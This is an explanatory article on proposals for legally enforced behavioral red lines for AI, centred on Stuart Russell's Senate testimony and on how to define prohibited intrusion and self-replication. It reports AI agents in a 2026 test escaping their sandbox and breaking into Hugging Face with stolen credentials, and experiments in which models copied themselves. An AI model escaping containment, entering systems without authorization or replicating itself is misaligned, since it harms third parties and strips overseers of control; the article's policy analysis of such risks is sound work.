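# Legally Enforced Red Lines for AI Behavior, with the Burden of Proof on Developers

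## What a behavioral red line is

A behavioral red line is a legal prohibition on something an artificial intelligence (AI) system itself does, whether or not any person intended or asked for it. The usual examples are copying itself to other machines without permission, breaking into computers, and helping someone build a biological weapon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the fullest case for such prohibitions, which he presented to the US Senate in 2023. Such a law would bar AI systems from a short list of named behaviors. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to show a regulator that it will not engage in any of them.

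The developer would bear the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the evidence. A regulator who remained unconvinced would not have to show that the system was dangerous.

People also use "red line" more loosely. Some mean a use prohibition, a ban on people applying AI to a given purpose, such as social scoring (rating citizens on their conduct). Others mean a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. These rules bind different parties at different times, and a break-in from the summer of 2026 illustrates the differences.

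### A break-in nobody ordered

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a test OpenAI ran in early July 2026 to see how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had weakened the models' cybersecurity guardrails for the test and put the models in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment whose only link to the outside ran through third-party software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a hub for AI development, and carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days.

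The AI agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Nobody had told them to enter Hugging Face. In earlier reports of AI-driven hacking, people had instructed the AI to break in and had stayed involved to some degree. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking* treats the Hugging Face case as notable because apparently no malicious human was behind it and no human directed the agents step by step.

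The most obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a forty-year-old US statute that makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorization. It is a rule for people, and much of it depends on what they knew and intended. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had that intent. He added that if an agent did something intentionally, a prosecutor would struggle to attribute that to its maker. Mondaq points to a provision of the act with a recklessness standard, which might apply to a company that switches off guardrails while leaving a network connection open. But the recklessness standard covers only the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

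Civil law offers more scope for holding developers liable. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* explains that a company suing for negligence would have to show that the AI developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The developer would probably answer that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but that answer gets weaker with each new incident, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, also stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself, though it leaves them other defenses. No court had yet decided how to determine intent under the hacking statute when a program makes the intrusion rather than a person. An appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under that statute against the AI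 company Perplexity, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users.

A behavioral red line would make most of this inquiry unnecessary. The rule would prohibit AI systems from entering a computer without authorization. OpenAI's models did so, and that would establish the breach regardless of what any engineer knew or wanted. A use prohibition would have applied only if someone at OpenAI had set out to use the models against Hugging Face. Under a capability threshold, the models' skill at hacking would have been a reason to demand stronger containment, but not an offense.

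The break-in happened during a test, before any release of the prototype, but Russell would require proof at release. To prevent a case like this one, a legislator would have to extend the requirement to testing inside the company.

### The systems the rule would bind

It may seem odd that a company could be surprised by its own product. The reason lies in how developers make these systems.

A large language model is a neural network that its developer trains first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training makes an enormous number of small adjustments to them. Nobody writes instructions that specify the resulting behavior. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, contrasted this with most of the earlier history of AI, when engineers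 designed systems component by component and could usually predict whether a change would improve them.

A model trained on language is general-purpose because people use language for nearly everything. It can take on a very wide range of tasks, many of which its developer did not foresee. It is also a black box in that engineers can inspect all its parameters but cannot understand them well enough to predict what the model will do. Russell added that training a model to imitate human writing may give it human-like objectives, and that no one can determine which ones or when they might affect its behavior.

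A model that only answers questions can do harm only through what someone does with the answer. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. It can act on the world directly, and it chooses many of the steps itself. The models chose the Hugging Face intrusion as a step toward completing a task that OpenAI had given them.

Developers use guardrails, meaning added training and filters, to try to make a model refuse or avoid unwanted outputs. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past them. Security researchers and criminals deliberately search for jailbreaks, so a model that behaves well with ordinary users may still fail against a determined attacker. Guardrails are least effective in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run, copy and alter it. Russell told the Senate in 2023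 that removing the guardrails from such models was "trivially easy".

### Uses and behaviors

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025) gave the clearest early statement of the distinction between what people do with AI and what AI systems do. Russell wrote it with eight other members of a council on the future of AI. Its example of an unacceptable use is video surveillance, where the European Union's AI Act limits what people may do with AI-based tools. Its example of an unacceptable behavior is an agent watching someone through a webcam because this would help it do a better job for a user. The behavior is unacceptable even when the user's request is legitimate.

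They expected limits on human conduct and limits on technological systems to work differently in practice. A limit on human conduct typically takes effect after the fact, through penalties for violators. A limit on a technological system can also be a design requirement, as it is for other machines. The mix of penalties and design requirements depends on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

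*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on OECD.AI, a policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, makes the same distinction but sets a stricter standard for behavior. Under its definitions, use prohibitions limit those who deploy and use AI, while behavioral red lines apply to the design of the system, which must obey them even when explicitly instructed otherwise. For example, an agent must not track the neighbors' movements for a user who is worried about security. It must also resist users who try to jailbreak it into doing so, a much stricter requirement than not spying on its own initiative.

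A use prohibition and a behavioral red line can both cover the same harm, such as the making of biological weapons. A use prohibition would forbid a person to make one with an AI system, but a would-be terrorist already intends to commit a far worse crime and is unlikely to be deterred by the ban. The OECD.AI post instead restricts the system's behavior, requiring it to refuse every request for such help and never give an unauthorized user detailed, actionable assistance. The duty then falls on a developer, whom a regulator can identify and question before anyone has asked the system anything.

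The same post lists impersonation twice, once as a use and once as a behavior. The first rule forbids people from directing an AI system to mimic a particular person's voice, face or writing, because that enables fraud. The second forbids the system from claiming to be human or suggesting that it has a physical presence. A fraudster who clones a politician's voice breaks the first rule, and a companion chatbot that tells a user it is a real woman in Ohio breaks the second, possibly without anyone having planned it.

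The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a campaign that began in September 2025 and that Russell has signed, sorts the cases differently. It lists AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human as a matter of *use*, while the World Economic Forum article lists the same harm as a behavior. Choosing between the two headings means choosing who must answer for the harm, and whether they must do so before or after it happens.

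### What a system can do and what it does

Capability thresholds are harder to distinguish from behavioral red lines, because much writing on red lines confuses what a system can do with what it does. The Global Call describes behaviors as "what the AI systems can do". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of 76 experts, groups "applications, capabilities and behaviors" together as subjects of red lines. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is mostly about capability red lines, which would require a developer to show before release that its model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

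That last demand places the burden of proof where Russell's does but requires different evidence. A system that cannot write working attack code will not break into a computer that way, so proving inability would go a long way toward proving good behavior. But a system may be very good at breaking into computers and never do it without permission. By 2026 some models could find and exploit hard-to-detect flaws in all kinds of software, and their developers could hardly have shown that the models lacked this ability. A ban on the capability would outlaw such models, while a behavioral red line would allow them if the developer could show that they stay within what someone has authorized.

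The difference matters because many of these abilities are dual use, with legitimate as well as harmful applications. Defenders look for software flaws so they can fix them before attackers exploit them. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reported that Russell himself was working with a team across California universities on using AI to screen email for phishing and watch for suspicious programs on a network.

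A capability threshold in the ordinary sense is less strict than a ban. At the Seoul AI Safety Summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation, so a developer with that mitigation in place may cross them. A developer may not cross a behavioral red line even with mitigation, though the line's wording may allow for authorized cases.

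The categories sometimes overlap. The OECD.AI post uses the language of capability in a passage on behavior when it requires systems to be "unable" to conduct public surveillance. The Global Call proposes to prohibit systems that persuade better than human experts *and* are used to manipulate large populations, so a breach requires both a capability and a use.

### Before release or after harm

*Ex ante* rules apply in advance, while *ex post* rules attach consequences to harm already done. The World Economic Forum article puts registration, licensing and certification in the first group, and fines and liability in the second. Certification might involve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The strictest *ex ante* rule is pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a system until a regulator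 accepts the evidence that the system complies.

The case for acting in advance rests on harms that nobody can undo. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and even criminal penalties may be adequate for some injuries but cannot deter behavior that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. The argument gives much weaker support for requiring advance proof on other proposed red lines, such as defamation or leaking someone's address, because courts already deal with those harms afterwards.

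Some rules apply before release but do not place the burden of proof on the developer, where Russell wants it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, presented a draft bill to US lawmakers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that it found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. Developers would have to test their models and give independent evaluators access. But the government could block a release only if it found such a risk, so a model could be released even if nobody could establish much either way about its safety. Russell's rule would keep that model off the market.

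### Why name behaviors

In 2023, Russell decided against a general requirement that AI systems be safe because he considered "safe" too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He told reporters in Hong Kong in January 2025 that a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that no one can easily define safety, whereas anyone can list some things the system should definitely not do. A developer can at least try to prove that a model will not copy itself, but it is hard to know how to begin proving that the model is safe in general.

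He also had an indirect aim. To meet the requirement, developers would have to do more research on making AI systems predictable and controllable, which he thought they needed to do anyway. This is why the World Economic Forum article asks for lines that are hard to comply with as well as clear enough to test. Complying should take far more than a simple filter on a model's outputs.

That article offers nine candidates. An AI system must not:

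- replicate itself;
- break into computer systems;
- advise on weapons of mass destruction;
- physically attack people;
- impersonate a human;
- defame real persons;
- conduct unauthorized surveillance;
- disseminate private information;
- discriminate.

Russell and his colleagues did not recommend that any of these become law, and they conceded that several are hard to define. They also did not intend the list to be complete. Russell had told the Senate that such requirements are necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a chatbot that invents legal precedents, one of the harms he described in that testimony, breaks none of the nine.

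## The proposal made to the US Senate in 2023

Russell took his proposal to a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven large AI companies. The announcement mentioned several forms of unacceptable behavior by AI systems, but the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the official hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted the witnesses to help him write enforceable laws.

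### The July testimony

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell proposed that AI developers should have to show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before selling them, as providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches already do. He accepted that some developers might be unable to comply, writing, "If that's not possible, so be it." To commentators who had argued that nobody could regulate AI, or that it was too late to try, he replied that governments already regulate these other products, and that far more rules apply to sandwiches than to AI systems.

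Russell knew that large language models are black boxes and that their developers might therefore have little evidence to show a regulator, but he did not think this justified lowering the requirement.

Russell's first proposal was for governments to license the companies that provide AI systems and keep a register of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He called this a prerequisite for effective regulation. A regulator has to know that a system exists before it can withdraw it. He did not think the paperwork had to be burdensome. A US restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, and roughly 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

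He then named behaviors that should disqualify a system. Two of them, self-replication and breaking into other computers, came from AI safety research. He added a third, defaming real people, for the sake of the American public. Elsewhere in the testimony he wrote that systems offering guidance on biological and chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". He also suggested a rule against revealing proprietary or secret information from a system's training data.

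The evidence behind these entries was uneven. Russell supported the entry on weapons with an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For defamation, he pointed out that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. He gave no example of an AI system copying itself or breaking into a computer on its own, both of which were still predictions in 2023.

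A system that exhibited unacceptable behavior would have to leave the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. Russell argued at the hearing that withdrawal would give a company a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them so that it could understand them. The company might go out of business if it had to keep its product off the market until it could show that the behavior would never recur. Russell estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into startups pursuing human-level AI, far more than any government agency could spend on safety.

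Russell took another measure, the termination obligation, from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy developed in 2018. Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut a system down and use it when they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. The duty would also cover copies of the system and any active software derived from it. This requires much more than an off switch in the provider's own data center, because a system that has replicated itself may be running on machines the provider does not control.

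Finally, he wanted a new federal agency with the power to make rules. He doubted that Congress could keep up with the field by passing bills. The European Union had to add a new section to its AI Act while the law was still in draft, because legislators had not considered large language models when they began. An agency would also bring expertise into the government and make it easier for the United States to coordinate with other countries.

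Separately from its list of behaviors, the proposal demanded an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. Both demands have counterparts among the nine behaviors in the World Economic Forum article of March 2025, which include impersonating a human and physically attacking people.

### Why he asked for a minimum

Russell's main worry was that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves. He told the Senate that nobody knew how to write the obvious remedy, a prohibition on the systems that threaten such a loss of control. No one could state a criterion that would exclude only the systems posing an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity, or identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to them. A broad criterion would ban a great many harmless systems,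 while a narrow one might miss the dangerous one.

The opposite approach would be to require a design already known to be safe, as nuclear regulators can. Russell saw no such design for AI. Developers had methods for improving a model's behavior after its initial training, such as having people rank its answers and training it on the rankings. He considered these methods "highly porous" and wrote that, if they were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

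With neither approach available, Russell turned to requirements that every system should meet, whatever its overall level of danger. A regulator can tell, without a theory of existential risk, that a program has copied itself onto another machine. Some of the behaviors are also connected with the larger danger. He expected that a capable system pursuing the wrong objective might acquire resources and try to prevent people from interfering, and copying itself or entering other computers would help with both. Defamation has no such connection, but it was a harm that was already happening and that few people would defend.

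Russell thought that further progress toward human-level AI was likely to lead to unacceptable risk unless safety improved. Yet a system could satisfy every item on the list and still present that risk. To address that remaining risk, he relied largely on the research that developers would have to do to comply.

### The hearing

Most of the senators' questions had little to do with prohibited behaviors. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Google's stake in the company and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. She also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

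Blumenthal came closest to the proposal. He asked whether the law should require what Microsoft called "safety brakes", a means of shutting a system down, and Amodei agreed that this made sense. All three witnesses supported a duty to report dangerous failures. Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls, but as a state attorney general he had seen many consumers ignore them, and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. His worry applies mainly to models that people have already downloaded, because a company can switch off a chatbot for everyone if it runs on the company's own servers.

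Amodei's proposal resembled Russell's in requiring new models to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government experts. But he warned that the science of testing was at an early stage and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. He expected some unsafe systems to pass the tests, so he supported recalls as a backup. Russell hoped for stronger evidence than testing. He preferred approaches that offer "mathematical guarantees" to those that offer a best effort, though he agreed that nobody had solved the problem yet.

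This disagreement matters most when the evidence is poor. Amodei feared that, without good measurement, regulation would amount to "a rubber stamp". He assumed that a regulator who could not tell whether a system was safe would approve it. Under Russell's principle, the regulator would have to refuse, so poor testing would stop releases altogether.

The third witness, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. He asked for licenses, standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with "unacceptable levels of risk". He proposed judging risk by who has access to a system, how well its conduct matches human intentions, how intellectually powerful it is, and how much it can affect the world. A regulator using these factors could stop a dangerous system that had not yet done anything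 on Russell's list. But the regulator would have to judge the overall risk, and Russell had just told the same senators that nobody could write a criterion for the gravest risk.

Bengio also gave more thought to what would happen if regulation failed. He estimated, without explaining his reasoning to the senators, that the right rules might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but he expected some people to ignore them. He therefore wanted non-profit laboratories to develop countermeasures with allied countries.

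All three worried about open models, but they stressed different remedies. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Amodei thought the models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he expected the danger to grow within two or three years and noted that developers cannot monitor or alter a model after releasing it. Russell, discussing liability, compared releasing a model openly to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, where a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place would not absolve the seller.

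Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell called for an agency and for the removal of systems that engage in unacceptable behaviors. Bengio wanted investment in safety to match investment in making AI more capable. Amodei repeated his call for testing and said he was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should run it, as long as it happened fast.

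### Proof before release

In July, Russell had stated as a general principle that providers must show compliance. But his passage on unacceptable behaviors specified only what should happen to a system that exhibited one, and a reader could have taken this for a recall rule. He removed the ambiguity on December 6, 2023, in a statement to the Senate's AI forum for a session on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". He made the developer's burden of proof his "one basic principle". Before release, developers would have to supply proofs that their systems would not engage in certain behaviors. A system that engaged in them anyway would be immediately terminated and removed from the market.

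He also called these behaviors "red lines", a phrase that does not appear in the July testimony. Fortune (2023) had already used the phrase in September, when it described his proposals as a series of red lines that governments across the globe would lay down.

The list changed a little. Russell left out weapons guidance, although he discussed the danger elsewhere in the statement. He also narrowed the rule on proprietary or secret information to classified information relevant to national security. He offered the items only as examples, so the omission probably does not mean he had changed his mind about weapons.

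The largest extension concerned open-source systems, as Russell called open-weight models. If one of them crossed a red line, the order to terminate it would cover every copy. Each copy would therefore have to register itself and contain code that a regulator could activate to shut it down. Russell did not explain how to stop people from deleting that code, and anyone able to strip out a model's guardrails could presumably delete it too. In July he had written that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible", and he had looked instead to hardware that checks a program before running it. He later argued in *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, that the only solution for open models is a safety lock that chipmakers build in and nobody can remove.

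### The essay and later statements

Russell developed the argument in *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, an essay he wrote after the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The title contrasts adding safety to a system after building it with building systems that are safe from the start. He gave four examples of red lines and argued that large language models could not be shown to comply even with those. Three of the four were on both of his Senate lists.

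| Behavior | July 2023 testimony | December 2023 statement | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Breaking into computers | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Defaming real people | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Advising on weapons | Biological and chemical | Not listed | Biological |
| Revealing secrets | Suggested as a possible rule | Classified information only | Not listed |

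By September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines began, readers were treating the essay as part of that campaign. *Red Lines* (AG, 2025), a critical blog post, introduced it as an article supporting the initiative. AG thought language models were so prone to error that the only sensible regulation would be to bar them from life-critical applications. This use prohibition would keep a chatbot from making decisions in an intensive care unit, but it would not stop a model from breaking into another company's computers during a test.

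In a January 2026 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell still described the idea in much the same terms as in 2023.

The next month, at a meeting in New Delhi, he compared the limit on failure risk for European nuclear plants, below one in ten million per year, with estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said some companies put the extinction risk at 10 to 20 percent, and engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60 or 70 percent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures that Mint gives yield a factor of one million to seven million, and they compare a yearly rate with a single overall probability, so the calculation is loose, though the gap is enormous either way.

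Unlike a list of behaviors, a numerical limit on the risk of extinction would directly address Russell's main worry. But to apply it, a regulator would need a credible way to calculate the risk from a particular system, and nobody had one. Russell had described this difficulty to the Senate in 2023.

In September 2026 Russell applied his argument to the debate over slowing AI down. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had just proposed that the industry moderate its progress. In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compared merely slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "non-negotiable preconditions" for release, like a barrier across a racetrack that a developer may pass only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. He thought Amodei recognized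 this too and was asking for the right thing.

### What Congress did

At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal listed rules on which he saw the parties starting to agree, including licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing and auditing, limits on certain uses in elections and nuclear warfare, and data access for researchers. In September 2023, he and Hawley published a framework for legislation built around licensing. An independent oversight body would register and license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on conditions including testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The senators adopted much of the administrative side of Russell's proposal but did not list behaviors that would disqualify a system.

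Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, was narrower. It would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced systems. A developer could not release such a system without taking part and giving the department the information it requests, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not make release depend on a satisfactory result, so it would give the government evidence about a system without putting the burden of proof on its developer.

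Federal licensing was still only a demand in September 2026. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California, listed five things the government must do, beginning with creating a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear power and airplanes. He also called for certification before release and criminal penalties for releasing a model without it. His plan is close to Russell's proposal in its timing but has stricter penalties. The certificate's content would also differ, because Khanna wanted developers to certify their means of containment, such as kill switches, and did not name behaviors that a system must avoid.

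The government had already taken one model off the market that summer without a licensing law. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman's account of a podcast interview with Russell, describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after its release, because tests had shown alarming cyberattack capabilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had also begun quiet talks with the major AI companies about a regulatory system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. He said such talks would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

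## Defining a prohibited behavior precisely enough to test

A regulator cannot ask for proof until the law states what a developer has to prove. A rule that AI systems must not break into computers is easy to understand, but it is harder to apply when an engineer has to decide whether any of ten thousand logged commands broke it. Campaigners for red lines have mostly put off defining them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to future "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". A critic who writes as habryka objected that "The central question is what are the lines!" in an online exchange with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organize the campaign.

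### What a definition has to do

In *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which AG quotes at length, Russell gave three reasons for defining a red line clearly. First, safety engineers should be able to tell easily whether a system has crossed it, possibly by running a program that checks. Second, a developer can try to prove that the system will never cross it, whatever input it receives, and anyone who doubts this can look for a counterexample. Third, after release, a monitor can detect a violation and trigger a shutdown.

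The second reason requires a more precise definition than most laws need. Courts can settle odd cases under a theft statute after somebody has taken something. But a developer who must prove compliance before release needs to know in advance how odd cases will be decided, because the proof has to cover them.

Russell also wanted each line to mark behavior that an ordinary person would find obviously unacceptable. Such a law would be easier to pass, and few people would think it unfair to make developers show compliance. AG replied that an ordinary person would be wrongly horrified by many routine industrial tasks. That is a good reason not to ask the public how dangerous a process is, but Russell's criterion is about outcomes. People don't need engineering training to see that a program shouldn't install itself on a stranger's server.

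The World Economic Forum article adds that a line should apply consistently across contexts, places and times. Russell and his co-authors admitted that some of their own candidates do not meet this standard. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the groups that discrimination law protects.

### A yes-or-no test

One way to define a red line exactly is to write it as a test on the record of a run. Let *r* be that record, containing every input the system received and every action it took. The test *T*(*r*) gives 1 if the system crossed the line and 0 if it did not. A system complies if *T*(*r*) = 0 for every record it could produce under any sequence of inputs. A critic can refute a developer's claim of compliance with one input sequence that leads to a record with *T*(*r*) = 1.

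*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) has a similar formula for single steps. A function *V*(*s*, *a*) equals 1 when taking action *a* in situation *s* would be a serious prohibited act, and the software that carries out the system's actions must then block it. The paper offers the formula only as an example of how to specify a requirement and does not claim that any system satisfies it. It adds that, in practice, a prohibition has to be broken down into smaller, verifiable rules, which depend on the system's purpose, the authority attached to its tools and the rights of the people affected.

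A test like this can flag an innocent record or pass a record of the kind of harm legislators had in mind. Perfect monitoring would prevent neither error, because both come from the wording of the prohibition. Broader wording causes the test to flag more innocent records, while narrower wording causes it to pass more harmful ones.

A poorly worded prohibition does more harm when the developer carries the burden of proof. If it is too broad, the developer has to prove that its system won't do harmless things, and a useful product may never reach the market. If it is too narrow, a developer can honestly prove compliance and then release a system that causes the same harm in a way the prohibition doesn't cover.

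Translating a ban into formal logic does not remove the difficulty. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) translates part of the European Union's list of banned practices into a logic that proof-checking software can process, and tests the result on an invented case. One condition for a ban is that the system has the purpose of distorting someone's behavior. The software can work out what follows once someone has entered that a system has this purpose, but it cannot determine whether the system has it.

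### Two boundaries and a grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes a way to make a vague prohibition testable. Policymakers, regulators and experts first draw one boundary around behavior that is definitely acceptable and another around behavior that is definitely unacceptable. They then study specific cases in the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. The burden of proof shifts to developers only after that.

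A rule against intrusion would allow an agent to log in to a server that its owner has asked it to repair, but not to guess passwords on a hospital's records system. Loading a page of customer data that a company put on the open web by mistake falls between these cases, because the page needs no password but the company plainly did not mean to make it public. A ruling on this case would settle many others like it.

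The method leaves open how to treat grey cases that nobody has decided yet. If developers have to prove only that a system avoids the definitely unacceptable acts, everything in the grey area is in effect legal. Requiring them to prove that it stays within the definitely acceptable acts would in effect ban the whole grey area. This second standard is closer to Russell's principle that doubt counts against release, but it also makes a badly drawn line much more harmful.

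A developer can sometimes do without an exact definition by proving something simpler and stronger than the law requires. Suppose an agent can connect only to ten machines on a fixed list, and the owners of all ten have agreed. The developer can then show that the agent doesn't break into any other machine over the network, without knowing exactly what the law prohibits. However, this restriction limits what the agent can do.

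### Breaking into a computer

An agent might find a flaw in a web shop's login page, get in and copy one customer's record to show that it could. This is a break-in unless the shop hired a security firm to attack it and the firm used the agent, in which case it is a service the shop is paying for. The agent's commands may be identical in both cases, so no program that reads only the commands can determine whether the attack was covered by a contract.

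Suppose next that the contract covers the shop's own servers, and the agent follows a saved connection from one of them into the company that processes the shop's payments. The shop could not have authorized this, because those computers belong to the payment company. The agent has crossed the line partway through an otherwise legitimate job. To detect this, the test has to compare each machine the agent enters with the scope of the contract.

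Using a password found in a file is harder to judge. A programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds a database password in a settings file and uses it to log in. The agent hasn't bypassed any security, so a definition based on bypassing security would miss this case. If the team stored the password there for the program the agent is repairing, using it on a test database probably falls within the task. Using an administrator's personal password from forgotten notes probably does not, although the login looks the same.

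These cases suggest roughly this definition: an AI system breaks into a computer when it gains access to a machine, account or store of data without permission for the task from anyone entitled to give it. The usual short version replaces the condition about permission with the word "unauthorized". A tester can find the access in the record, but has to look outside the system to establish ownership and permission.

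A legislator then has to decide what happens when a user lies. If the line depends on actual permission, an agent can cross it because someone falsely claimed to own a server, and no developer could prove in advance that this will never happen. A burden of proof would work much better if the law instead required the agent to have permission in a prescribed form, such as a signed list of machines, before it enters any of them, because a program can check that. Forged and mistaken lists would still get through, but the law can pursue that as fraud by the person who supplied the list.

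Other drafters have tried to define prohibited hacking without referring to authorization. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. Silicon UK reported that the one on hacking covers autonomous cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This wording doesn't prohibit ordinary security testing, but it needs a figure for "serious", and nobody can apply it until someone has measured the damage. An agent that secretly copied a company's files might cause no measurable loss.

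The Global Call's version would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Its minimum cases include an agent that can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, and one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A laboratory could test for these abilities before release. But because the line is a capability threshold, it would not cover a less capable agent that used someone's password to enter a small firm's accounts.

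Authorization is hard to avoid because it matters to five of the nine candidates in the World Economic Forum article. The article uses it to qualify intrusion, self-replication, surveillance and the disclosure of private information, and allows a possible exception to the rule against physical attacks for authorized military uses.

### Copying itself

Self-replication looks easier. The OECD.AI post considers it more open to a technical definition because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes".

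A first attempt at an exact definition might be that an AI system crosses the line if its own actions cause a working copy of it to run where no human had approved one. We can test this definition against four ordinary events.

| Event | New working copy? | Human approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly backup stores the model's files | No, the files are only in storage | Yes, in advance | Not crossed |
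| Cloud software starts more copies of a chatbot when traffic rises | Yes | Yes, up to a set limit | Not crossed |
| An agent starts ten sub-agents that run the same model | Yes | Depends on the terms of the product | Grey |
| An agent copies its parameters to an outside server and starts them | Yes | No | Crossed |

The backup is acceptable because a stored file does nothing. But an agent could save its own files where it knows another program will start them, so the test has to track what happens to a copy after the agent makes it. Automatic scaling is acceptable because a person chose the limit and ordinary software, rather than the model, starts the copies. An agent with control of the cloud account could raise that limit, and the person's approval would not cover the extra copies.

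Sub-agents are the hardest part of defining replication. Counting every new sub-agent as a replica would mean that a product that divides a long task among helpers breaks the law many times a day, while counting none would let an agent start thousands. A sensible rule would limit how many sub-agents an approval covers and require that the developer be able to stop them all at once, since the worry about replication is that people lose the ability to shut a system down.

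An agent also includes more than its model. It could copy only its instructions, its notes and an access key to an outside server, and keep sending requests from there to the model in the developer's data center. The model's parameters would not have moved, and the developer could stop the copy by canceling the key, but the copy would be running on a machine that nobody approved. The definition has to state whether "itself" means the model or the whole agent.

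Small differences in wording change these results. The Beijing scientists' text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, would require explicit human approval "and assistance" for any copying or self-improvement by an AI system. Read literally, the assistance requirement would forbid automatic scaling, because nobody assists with each copy. The text also limits what a system is able to do. It covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. This closes a loophole, since an agent could otherwise train a slightly different successor, but it means someone must measure similarity.

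Whether a human approved the copying also affects how to interpret experiments. Researchers at Fudan University reported that two models produced "separate and functioning replicas", one in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. According to BGR, the researchers had told the models to clone themselves. The result is evidence that the models can copy themselves, but the copying arguably would not violate a red line that allows it with human approval.

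### Helping with weapons

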